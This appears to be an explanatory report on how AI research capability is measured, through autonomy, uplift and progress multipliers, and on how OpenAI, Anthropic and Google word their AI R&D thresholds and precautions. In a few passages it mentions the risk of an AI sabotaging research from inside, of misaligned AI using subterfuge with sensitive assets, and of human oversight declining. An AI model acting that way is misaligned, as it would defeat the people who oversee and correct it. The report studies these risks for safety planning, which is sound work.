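# Measuring AI research capability: what a model does alone and how much it speeds up human researchers

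## Research done alone and research done with people

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. People once did all of it, but AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments at the leading companies. This raises the prospect of AI speeding up the development of better AI. Developers have promised to take precautions if that prospect comes close, and keeping that promise requires measuring how close it is.

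AI research capability can be measured by how much research a model does without help, and by how much more research people get done when they work with it. One measure can rise much more than the other, so a developer that tracks only one, perhaps because it is cheaper, may miss the change it was looking for.

### What AI research consists of

In an invented example, a researcher has the idea that a language model would learn arithmetic faster if its training data put the easy problems first. Somebody then has to write the code that reorders the data, train two small models, keep both runs from crashing, and work out whether the difference in scores is real or noise. Finally, somebody has to choose a direction, either trying the trick on a large model at great expense or dropping it and working on something else.

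Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, sort such tasks by the two main research jobs at AI companies. Their report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas to test with scarce computing power. Research engineers write and debug the code, monitor the runs and build the datasets. The report also arranges the work as a ladder, from software and hardware engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. Tasks higher up take longer, depend on more context and require more experience.

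Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) rated engineering as easier to automate than generating ideas. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes much the same pattern inside the company. Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May and could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it remained much weaker at choosing goals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar pattern outside the company. In the roughly 400,000 coding sessions it analysed, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

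The gap between models and human researchers in choosing what to do next may be closing, though the evidence is thin. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and had its models propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, with access to how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

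### Safety frameworks, and why speed counts as a danger

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer commits in advance to stronger precautions as its models become more capable. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and has advised many developers on these frameworks, describes the precautions as proportional to the abilities that a developer measures or forecasts. A framework usually names several dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold for each. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer must tighten security around the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), control the model's use more strictly, argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable, or pause. Several companies' frameworks include automated AI R&D among these abilities, though the wording differs a good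 deal.

AI R&D differs from the other capabilities on the list because faster research hurts nobody by itself, whereas a model that helps someone make a pathogen contributes directly to a harm. The worry is how faster research affects every other precaution.

The simplest effect of faster AI progress is that it leaves less time to evaluate each model. Suppose a company needs three months to test a new model properly and produces a new generation every twelve months. If progress becomes four times as fast and testing does not speed up, the next generation will be ready on the day the tests finish. Legislators, regulators and the company's own executives would also have less time to act, and their procedures are much slower than testing.

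Toner and colleagues expect human oversight to decline as AI takes on more of the work, because people would be able to follow fewer of the results and competition would leave less time to review them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that researchers who no longer handle the code lose the detailed knowledge they would need to spot an error in it, and that a handful of people could end up making the decisions about dangerous systems. They also give reasons why oversight could improve. AI systems leave extensive logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on oversight. Safety research could speed up as well, though it may speed up less than other research because safety is harder to measure than capability.

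Theft of a model's weights makes both problems worse. A model that accelerates AI research does so for whoever holds the weights, so a rival who steals them gains faster progress as well as the model, and may be less careful about testing. This is why AI R&D thresholds often trigger security requirements.

Faster research leaves people less time, even if they still work on every step. Their understanding suffers most when they stop doing the work, so the loss of time and the loss of understanding depend on different things.

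### How far the experts disagree

Concern about automated AI R&D has spread well beyond the people who write safety frameworks. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D through international coordination. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, the signatories claim that the companies are close to fully automating AI R&D and that doing so would pose serious risks.

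The CSET workshop, a year earlier, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and those with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards very advanced systems. The other expected slower progress and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to different pictures of how automation proceeds:

- AI takes over a growing share of the research. The boost to productivity goes from perhaps 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold, and faster progress clears away each bottleneck soon after it appears.
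- AI takes over a growing share, but the extra research yields too little to keep the improvement going, and capabilities level off.
- AI automates coding and experiments but not, say, new research programmes or the running of data centres. Amdahl's law then applies, a rule from computer science: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to take up nearly all the time.
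- Progress keeps demanding new kinds of work that only people can do, so people stay central even if research moves very fast.

New data may not settle the matter, because each camp can explain the other's evidence. If someone who expects a plateau points to a model's clumsiness with a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects an explosion can reply that better software tools will fix it. If the share of automated tasks rises, the sceptic can answer that the easily specified tasks went first and that progress will stall on the rest. Companies' use of AI has grown enormously since the workshop, but both camps already had an explanation for that sort of evidence. Anthropic's own account partly supports both camps, since the company thinks a stall is unlikely but also reports that human review of code has become a new bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict.

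The participants also disagreed about what would follow outside the laboratory. Some thought that AI able to automate its own research would be good at almost everything else. Others expected it to need slow, costly data-gathering in each new field. They broadly agreed, however, that explosive scenarios are possible and justify preparation now.

### Autonomy, uplift and the progress multiplier

Autonomy is what an AI system accomplishes in research without human help during the work. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between a poor baseline and the best achievable result, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules before the work began. The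 project therefore shows a high degree of autonomy on a task that people had defined, but does not show whether the agents could have found the problem themselves.

A measurement of autonomy also depends on scaffolding and elicitation. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and the ability to run for a long time or in parallel. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best possible performance in a test.

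Uplift is the research output people produce with an AI system divided by what they produce without it, so 2x means twice as much. It depends on the people as well as the model, so the same model can give different uplift to different people. In Anthropic's coding sessions, Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject.

Output is hard to compare with and without AI, because people change what they do when a tool speeds up some of their work. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pieces of code, an hour each. AI halves the time for code but doesn't speed up the documents. The old day's work now takes six hours, an uplift of 1.33x. But the engineer now fills the day with four documents and eight pieces of code, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5x. Under simple assumptions,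 the gain in value lies between the two figures. The gap between them widens when AI makes possible large projects that nobody would have bothered with before.

The progress multiplier is how much faster AI capabilities improve overall because of AI assistance. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario of rapid AI development, uses the term "AI R&D progress multiplier" for this kind of speedup. Forecasters often measure overall progress by effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the methods that use it. For a forecasting study, METR (2025) defined a threefold acceleration as effective compute growing as much in two years as it previously did in six.

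Uplift and the progress multiplier differ because research needs computing power as well as labour, and a researcher who works twice as fast does not get twice as many chips. The size of the difference is disputed. Estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace of progress range from about 3.5x, calculated by METR researcher Kwa (2026), to roughly 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* attributes the higher estimate to Anthropic and rejects it as far too high.

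Autonomy concerns how research would go without the people, and uplift concerns how it would go without the AI. The blog Planned Obsolescence defines AI R&D as fully automated if the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines levels of AI by how much they speed up research labour compared with not having the AI. Its "3x AIs" resemble junior engineers and produce part of that speedup by working closely with people.

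### Two invented models

Imagine two models, X and Y, and a researcher who needs one unit of time for a typical task without AI.

Model X finishes 60% of tasks alone. Nobody can tell in advance which 60%, so the researcher must check every output, which takes half as long as doing the task. The researcher then does the failed 40% by hand. The average time per task is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 of the time it takes by hand, so the uplift is 1/0.9, or about 1.1x.

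Model Y finishes almost no tasks alone, because it loses track of the task or reaches a decision it cannot make. But the researcher spends 80% of the working day on execution (writing, running and fixing code), and Y cuts that time by 70%. The other 20%, spent on thinking and making decisions, takes as long as before. The average task therefore takes 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.44 of the original time, an uplift of about 2.3x.

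X would meet a threshold of "completes half of research tasks without help", even though it has barely changed the pace of research. Y would not, even though it has more than doubled the researcher's output. Only Y would meet a threshold of 2x uplift.

Small changes in the surroundings can change these numbers a lot. For X, time per task is the time a check takes plus the share of failures. If a better tool cut checking time from 0.5 to 0.1, uplift would rise to 2x with no change in what the model can do alone. If a check took more than 0.6, using X would slow the researcher down. A team could skip the checks, but it would not know which four outputs in ten were wrong. Y's uplift could not exceed 5x even if execution took no time, because the untouched 20% would remain.

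Chan and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks for AI R&D test the model by itself, while companies mostly use it alongside people. They propose giving the same tasks to people alone, AI alone and mixed teams. The potential for automation is high if AI alone does best, whereas people still add something if the mixed team does best.

Figures from inside companies need the same care. In *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, breaks the work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic applied this scale to its own research in *Measurements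 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Claude itself did the grading, from a sample of about 15,000 tasks.

That is a steep rise in six months, but the scale measures autonomy. A person still supervises and approves a level 4 task, and the rating does not record how long that takes. Two companies could both report 26% while their researchers work at very different speeds, if checks take as long as X's at one company and a minute at the other.

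## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind write their thresholds

A developer is not obliged to act on a figure like Anthropic's 26% unless it has said in advance which figure would matter and what would follow. OpenAI (which develops the GPT models), Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) have all done this for AI R&D, using both automation and acceleration thresholds. AI crosses an automation threshold when it can replace a specified researcher or team. It crosses an acceleration threshold when it speeds up research work or AI progress by a specified amount, whether or not people remain involved.

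The thresholds behind these labels differ greatly. How demanding a threshold is depends on what quantity the developer measures, whom or what it compares the AI with, which year it counts from, whether the AI's cost matters, and whether the threshold concerns what AI could do or what has already happened. The last factor affects how early a developer can act, because a developer can estimate what a new model could do before anyone uses it for research, but can confirm a speedup only after months of faster progress.

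### Replacing researchers

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a threshold called "ML R&D automation level 1" (ML stands for machine learning). A model reaches it when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable" total cost. "Any" could mean every such team, in which case the model must be able to replace even the team whose work is hardest to automate. It could also mean at least one, in which case a model might qualify by replacing only a team that tunes code for particular chips.

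Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, avoids that ambiguity. A model meets its automation condition if it could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of 5. That includes the people who choose research directions, so a model that could replace only nine out of ten teams would not meet the condition.

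The cost conditions matter because a company gains little speed from an artificial researcher that it cannot afford to run in large numbers. If a developer's researchers cost $1 billion a year and replacing them with AI would cost $4 billion, the AI would meet a limit of five times the human cost, but its cost would probably not count as "approximately comparable". If AI costs are falling, the looser condition is met earlier, which gives the developer some warning.

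OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no cost condition. It sets two levels, High and Critical, for what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. A model is Critical if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. One accepted sign of this is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but OpenAI does not say which scientists the agent must surpass, at which tasks, or by how much. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also criticises this omission. A model that only equalled a developer's whole research staff at the same cost would meet Anthropic's condition but might not count as superhuman. OpenAI's condition would also cover a superhuman agent that cost a hundred times a scientist's salary, which would fail the other two developers' cost tests.

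All three conditions concern what a model could do, so a developer with a good enough test could find out before replacing any employees that its model had met one of them.

### Speeding up researchers

Of the three companies' thresholds, only OpenAI's High level measures uplift. A model reaches it if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline.

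A fixed 2024 baseline captures gains that build up over several models. If a company compared each new model only with the one before, every step might look small and none would cross the threshold, even after ten steps had transformed the work. But researchers were already using AI to write code in 2024, so the comparison is between more AI and less AI, and the measured gain is smaller than it would be against no AI at all. The baseline is also hard to apply to people who joined OpenAI later, because they did no work there in 2024 to compare against. OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons uses an earlier baseline, the tools available in 2021.

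OpenAI does not state how many times faster the imagined assistant would make a researcher, and the figure is not obvious. The researcher in the earlier example spends 80% of the working day on execution and 20% on thinking and making decisions. If the assistant takes over half of the execution and works at the same time as the researcher, the researcher's time on a project falls to 60% of the original, an uplift of about 1.7x. If explaining tasks and checking results takes another 10% of the original time, the uplift is about 1.4x. An assistant who could take on more of the execution would raise both figures. People who agree that a model is "like a good research engineer" might therefore disagree considerably about how much it speeds up research.

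OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists five tests for this category, and in each one the model does the work itself. It looks for bugs in real internal experiments, writes low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, speeds up the training of a small language model, improves an existing model using a single chip, and enters machine-learning competitions. A high score is evidence of the skills a good assistant would need, but the tests do not measure uplift directly, so OpenAI has to infer how much more its researchers would get done with the model's help.

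### Speeding up AI progress

The other acceleration thresholds concern the pace at which AI improves. OpenAI also considers self-improvement Critical if a model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of a generation taking four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. The pace must also be sustainable for several months. At that pace, OpenAI would have produced about three generations in twelve weeks, possibly before it could say that it had crossed the threshold.

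OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a "leading indicator", a sign that appears before a change, and the faster generations a "lagging indicator", a sign that appears after it. OpenAI describes the Critical level as fully automated AI R&D, but the lagging indicator does not depend on how much work people still do. If AI made model generations arrive five times as fast, the company would reach Critical even if people still directed every project.

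Google's "ML R&D acceleration level 1" also depends on what has already happened. A model reaches this level once it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates as a result. Google doesn't give a number for "substantially" or a period for "historical", or say whether "AI progress" means its own or the whole field's. Two managers could therefore disagree about whether a 50% speedup crosses the threshold, and both could defend their answer from the text.

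Anthropic does give a number. Its acceleration condition requires twice the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, against two comparisons at once:

- the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI R&D;
- the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions, sustained over at least three model generations.

It must also be plausible that the doubling is due in substantial part to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The condition covers progress that Anthropic observes or expects, so the company does not have to wait for a completed doubling. It also does not have to prove that automation was the cause. These two features reduce the evidence needed, while the double comparison increases it.

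Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. Anthropic illustrates this in a footnote. If developers in an ordinary year use 3x as much computing power and their algorithms become 3x as efficient, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9x. Over two ordinary years, it grows 9 × 9 = 81x. A developer progressing at twice the ordinary rate would achieve roughly 81x in a single year.

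In the same example, if computing power still grew only 3x in the year, algorithms would have to become 27x as efficient to reach 81x. That would take three years at the ordinary pace, so algorithmic progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. With computing power scarce, researchers might have to more than triple their output to achieve that. Anthropic warns in the footnote that doubled progress is not the same as doubled productivity.

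OpenAI's fivefold speedup is much larger. Applied to the same invented baseline, it would mean 9^5, or about 59,000x, in one year. A company could double its pace and meet Anthropic's acceleration condition but still be well below the speed in OpenAI's Critical level.

| Threshold | Quantity | Comparison | Baseline date | Cost condition | Could do, or has happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Uplift | Giving each researcher a mid-career engineer as assistant | 2024 | None | Impact on researchers, which OpenAI estimates from tests of the model |
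| OpenAI: Critical, leading indicator | Autonomy | Research scientists, whom the agent must surpass | None | None | Could do |
| OpenAI: Critical, lagging indicator | Pace of progress, 5x | Time for an equivalent model generation | 2024 | None | Has happened, sustainably for several months |
| Anthropic: substitution | Autonomy | All its research scientists and engineers | None | Within a factor of 5 | Could do |
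| Anthropic: acceleration | Pace of progress, 2x | Expected rate without significant AI contributions, and fastest sustained rate without them | No fixed year | None | Has happened, or Anthropic expects it |
| Google: automation level 1 | Autonomy | Any of its teams working on AI capabilities | None | Approximately comparable | Could do |
| Google: acceleration level 1 | Pace of progress, "substantially" faster | Historical rates | Unspecified | None | Has happened |

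### How the wording has changed

OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025. Before that, the company's broader Model Autonomy category covered self-improvement along with a model's ability to copy itself and to carry out long plans without direction. OpenAI made self-improvement its own category because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and might be impossible to undo.

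The framework was still in use well over a year later. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations in California and the European Union, but called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra in September. In August it had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment.

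Anthropic has changed its wording much more often. Its first policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for models that could replicate and adapt on their own, but none for AI R&D. In October 2024 the company added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development, partly as an early warning that AI might soon automate research in other fields. It also downgraded the replication threshold to a checkpoint, at which it would test the model further and speed up work on safeguards.

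In March 2025 Anthropic split the AI R&D threshold in two. The lower threshold, which the company might reach fairly early, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. The upper threshold, meant for a much larger change, was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling" (the growth of effective compute).

If a model had crossed the lower level, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Two months later, the company explained that the danger it had in mind at this level was mostly sabotage by the AI from inside, which did not generally depend on anyone stealing the weights. Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out the lower level with confidence, and that its assessments had become more subjective than it liked.

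Anthropic rewrote the whole policy later that month. Version 3.4 no longer has an entry-level research threshold. It instead has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A model can meet that description without being able to do a junior researcher's job. The change puts the risk of sabotage under a more fitting heading but removes an intermediate threshold before automated research. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

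Anthropic has revised the acceleration condition twice since the rewrite. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, released in April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant the progress of capabilities. A developer whose researchers had become twice as productive would have crossed the threshold under the productivity reading, but might be far from it under the capabilities reading.

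In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it made progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed constant or fell because other sources of progress were shrinking. Suppose the fastest sustained growth in effective compute before AI helped was 9x a year. Progress then becomes harder, so that growth without AI would now be only 4x a year, but AI assistance raises it to 16x. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without AI, since 4 × 4 = 16. But 16x is still far below the 81x (9 × 9) needed to double the earlier record.

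Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each gain speeds up the next. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the combined trend may continue unchanged. The threshold is a reasonable way to detect this acceleration, but it is less useful for detecting dependence on AI. In the 16x case, AI would already account for half the pace of progress, and people might understand much less of the work than before. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

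### What follows when a model crosses

Google recommends security level 3 for its acceleration threshold and level 4 for its automation threshold. These levels broadly follow a scale that RAND, a US research organisation, developed for protecting model weights, on which higher levels are meant to stop more capable attackers. Level 3 may include controls that prevent anyone from gaining access alone and make it harder to move data out. Level 4 may add further isolation of the weights and better protection of the data centres.

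The difference arises because Google expects acceleration to stem from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". A thief who took only the weights would be missing part of what had made Google's research faster. The stolen model could still help the thief develop more powerful ones, so Google recommends substantially stronger security. But because the weights matter less, it judges that they don't justify measures that would greatly slow its own innovation. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power and a model that automates a whole team might quickly reach far more advanced capabilities. Google thinks this could be catastrophic, so it accepts the slower innovation that level 4 would bring.

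This argument limits the idea that a research-accelerating model benefits whoever holds the weights, but how much depends on the thief. A criminal group would lack the researchers, data and work habits that make the model useful, while a rival AI company would already have its own and could fit the stolen model into them. Part of any workflow is also scaffolding, which is software and can be stolen too. Google's case for the lower level is therefore weakest when the thief is a rival AI company, which would gain the most from faster research.

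The security levels are recommendations, and Google may use weaker security if, for example, its protection matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google says that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4. If a model crosses either threshold, Google also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model or using it internally in a high-risk way. Google does not require these deployment safeguards to keep developing the model.

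OpenAI's two self-improvement levels have very different consequences. A model that reaches High must be protected by security controls that meet the company's High standard. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks also requires safeguards against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The lighter treatment of self-improvement fits OpenAI's stated purpose for the High level, which is to ensure that the company has made real progress on safety research, operations and security before it reaches Critical. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework leaves that standard to be defined later.

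OpenAI attached the same instruction to its Critical level for cyberattacks. In August 2026, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and suspended many other jobs until they met stricter security rules, but some Astra training and testing continued. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with stronger safeguards. A halt under the self-improvement category might also be partial and last weeks, with OpenAI deciding when the new safeguards were good enough.

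Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. When AI reaches the automated R&D threshold, Anthropic plans to have completed ambitious security research projects and to keep central logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans systematic alignment assessments, better internal attempts to break its safeguards, and published risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter, and include security roughly at RAND's level 4 and protection against misuse by insiders, even the chief executive.

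Anthropic does not promise to meet the stricter standard alone, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It commits to delaying development and deployment as needed in two situations. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will wait until its own protections match theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless competitor, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments do not cover.

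Other developers have written less about AI R&D. Amazon's February 2025 framework set an automation threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Microsoft's framework from the same month tracked autonomy more generally, including the ability to do most coding tasks at expert level. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for AI R&D. None of these 2025 versions set an acceleration threshold like those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

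## Whether a team's speedup can be dangerous before full automation

Anyone who sets a threshold for AI research capability must first decide what it should measure. One developer might set the threshold at AI that can replace its researchers, believing that the pace will stay manageable while people still do essential work. Another might set it at AI that makes its researchers much faster, believing that a fast enough team is dangerous even with people in charge. Which developer is right depends on how fast a team can become while people still do part of the work, and on how much of that speed turns into faster AI progress.

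### How fast a team can go while people set the direction

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The company believed that Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields, and considered this enough to call the risk from automated research low for now. METR disputed that inference in May, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It argued that AI progress could still speed up massively, and bring the dangers Anthropic had linked to full automation, if AI did all the execution, including the engineering, experiments and analysis of results, while people set the overall direction.

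METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It objected to the form of the argument, because AI that cannot replace a developer's researchers might still greatly accelerate their research.

METR did not estimate how large such a speedup could be, but simple arithmetic gives an idea. Suppose execution takes up a share *s* of researchers' time, and AI makes it instant. A project then takes only 1 − *s* of the original time, so output rises by a factor of

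1 / (1 − *s*)

If *s*, the share of the work that is automated, is 80%, output rises to 5x. If it is 95%, output rises to 20x. Most of the gain comes from automating the last part of the work. Automating the first half only doubles output, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10x to 20x.

A test of whether a model can fully replace a research staff would pass a model as safe if it did 95% of the work but could not choose research directions, which is part of the staff's job. A developer with no other threshold would get the same result, "not yet", whether its researchers were working at two or twenty times their old speed.

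Real teams would fall short of these figures. If execution became ten times as fast instead of instant, the speedup in the 95% case would be about 7x. If execution were instant but checking the results took 5% of the original time, the speedup would be 10x. Such losses matter most at the top of the range, where only 5% of the work remains and another 5% doubles it. Still, 7x is a very large speedup for a team in which people make all the main decisions.

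### The case for guarding autonomy

Automating the last few per cent of the work may matter more than automating all the rest. If people still do 5% of the work, Amdahl's law caps the team's speedup at 20x, however good the models become. Once AI can do that part too, this cap no longer applies. Each better model then improves the whole workforce at once, and the company can add researchers by adding chips instead of spending years finding and training scarce experts.

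People also slow research down, because they sleep, hold meetings and argue about which ideas should get computing power. They can also act as a check by noticing that a result looks wrong, refusing to run an experiment or warning a regulator. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that uncertainty about alignment (whether AI systems reliably do what people intend) means developers must avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight".

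Substitution is also easier to define than uplift. A developer can ask whether the research would continue if the researchers left, and mainly has to specify which researchers and how much the AI may cost. Measuring uplift requires knowing what the same people would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe once everyone uses it.

These are good reasons to have an automation threshold, but they don't show that a developer can safely wait until it is reached. Suppose a researcher's project takes 40 hours, with 38 spent on execution and two on deciding what to do. If execution became instant, the researcher could direct twenty projects a week, spending two hours on each. Each project would get as much direction as before, but nobody would spend the 38 hours in which a person might have noticed a suspicious number or a strange piece of code. The researcher would still make every decision,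 while knowing much less about how the work was done.

People limit the speed of a team working 20 times faster than normal, but the team could still produce new models too quickly for someone who needs three months to test each one. A clearly defined threshold for full automation is also of limited use if the danger arrives before any model crosses it.

### Anthropic's argument from computing power

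The best reason to think that the danger will not arrive before full automation is that researchers need chips as well as time. Anthropic made this argument in April 2026 in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview. The company allowed that the model might dramatically accelerate progress without being able to replace most researchers, but considered this "unlikely by default".

Anthropic reasoned that much talent and computing power already goes into improving models, so a dramatic further acceleration would take something exceptional. AI might become broad enough to replace at least many senior researchers and engineers, or it might have extreme specialised skill in areas central to AI research. Anthropic expected such specialised skill to be readily apparent.

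Progress also depends on computing power, because researchers must test a promising idea at scale before they can rely on it. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff put their uplift from Mythos Preview at about 4x on average, compared with using no AI. Anthropic estimated that this would give a progress multiplier below 2x, and that doubling the rate of progress would take an uplift of about 40x.

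That estimate rests on the elasticity, which is the percentage rise in the rate of progress for each one per cent rise in research labour. Anthropic didn't give its figure, but a simplified formula recovers a rough one:

progress multiplier = uplift^*e*

Here *e* is the elasticity. The formula counts uplift as extra labour, keeps the supply of chips fixed, and does not account for ideas becoming harder to find as research advances. If 40x uplift doubles progress, *e* is about 0.19, and 4x uplift multiplies progress by about 1.3. If *e* is 0.5, 4x uplift is enough to double progress, and Anthropic would have reached a doubling in April. The table adds two other values of *e* and uses the earlier formula to show how much of the work AI would have to make instant.

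| Elasticity | Progress multiplier at 4x uplift | Uplift needed to double progress | Share of work that AI must make instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3x | about 40x | 97.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.5x | about 10x | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2x | 4x | 75% |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | about 2.7x | 63% |

With an elasticity of 0.19, Anthropic's two claims support each other. Doubling progress would require AI to make 97.5% of the work instant, and a model that could do that would be close to replacing the staff. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI would need to make only 75% of the work instant, and many people could still have essential jobs. Whether METR's scenario is a practical danger therefore depends heavily on the elasticity.

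A low elasticity is also a problem for the view that full automation is the real danger. With an elasticity of 0.19, uplift would have to reach about 5,000x for progress to run at five times the old pace, the speed in OpenAI's Critical level. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would have to reach 25x. If a limited supply of chips holds back a team of fast people that severely, it should also hold back a team of fast machines, which need chips of their own to run on. A defender of Anthropic's view could fairly answer that we can learn little about a 5,000-fold change from a formula fitted to small ones, but that also weakens confidence in the estimate at 40x.

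### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, thinks that Anthropic's 40x is far too high. He also doubts the 4x, partly because "productivity uplift" can mean several different things:

- Serial uplift of 4x means that AI is as useful as having the same employees do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding.
- Parallel uplift of 4x means that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees with similar skills. Greenblatt considers this much less valuable than 4x serial uplift.
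- Staff might also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This can exaggerate the gain, as it did for the engineer in METR's example who filled the saved time with extra code.

Greenblatt's own rough guess in April was a serial uplift of about 1.55x. To convert uplift into progress he uses a standard formula from economics, in which labour and compute (computing power for experiments) are multiples of their earlier levels:

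algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The exponents add to 1, so four times the labour and four times the chips would give four times the algorithmic progress. With the chips fixed, 4x labour gives about 2.15x. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect in this model. Overall progress therefore rises to about 1.75x. Doubling overall progress would take about 5.3x labour, or about 8x in a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, as Greenblatt understands it.

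Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and considers values for labour as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling overall progress would take about 3.7x labour at 0.7 and about 21x at 0.3. Anthropic's 40x is far higher than 5.3x, but the same formula gives 40x with an exponent of about 0.25, just below the range Greenblatt considers plausible. A modest disagreement about the exponent therefore leads to a large disagreement about how much uplift is safe.

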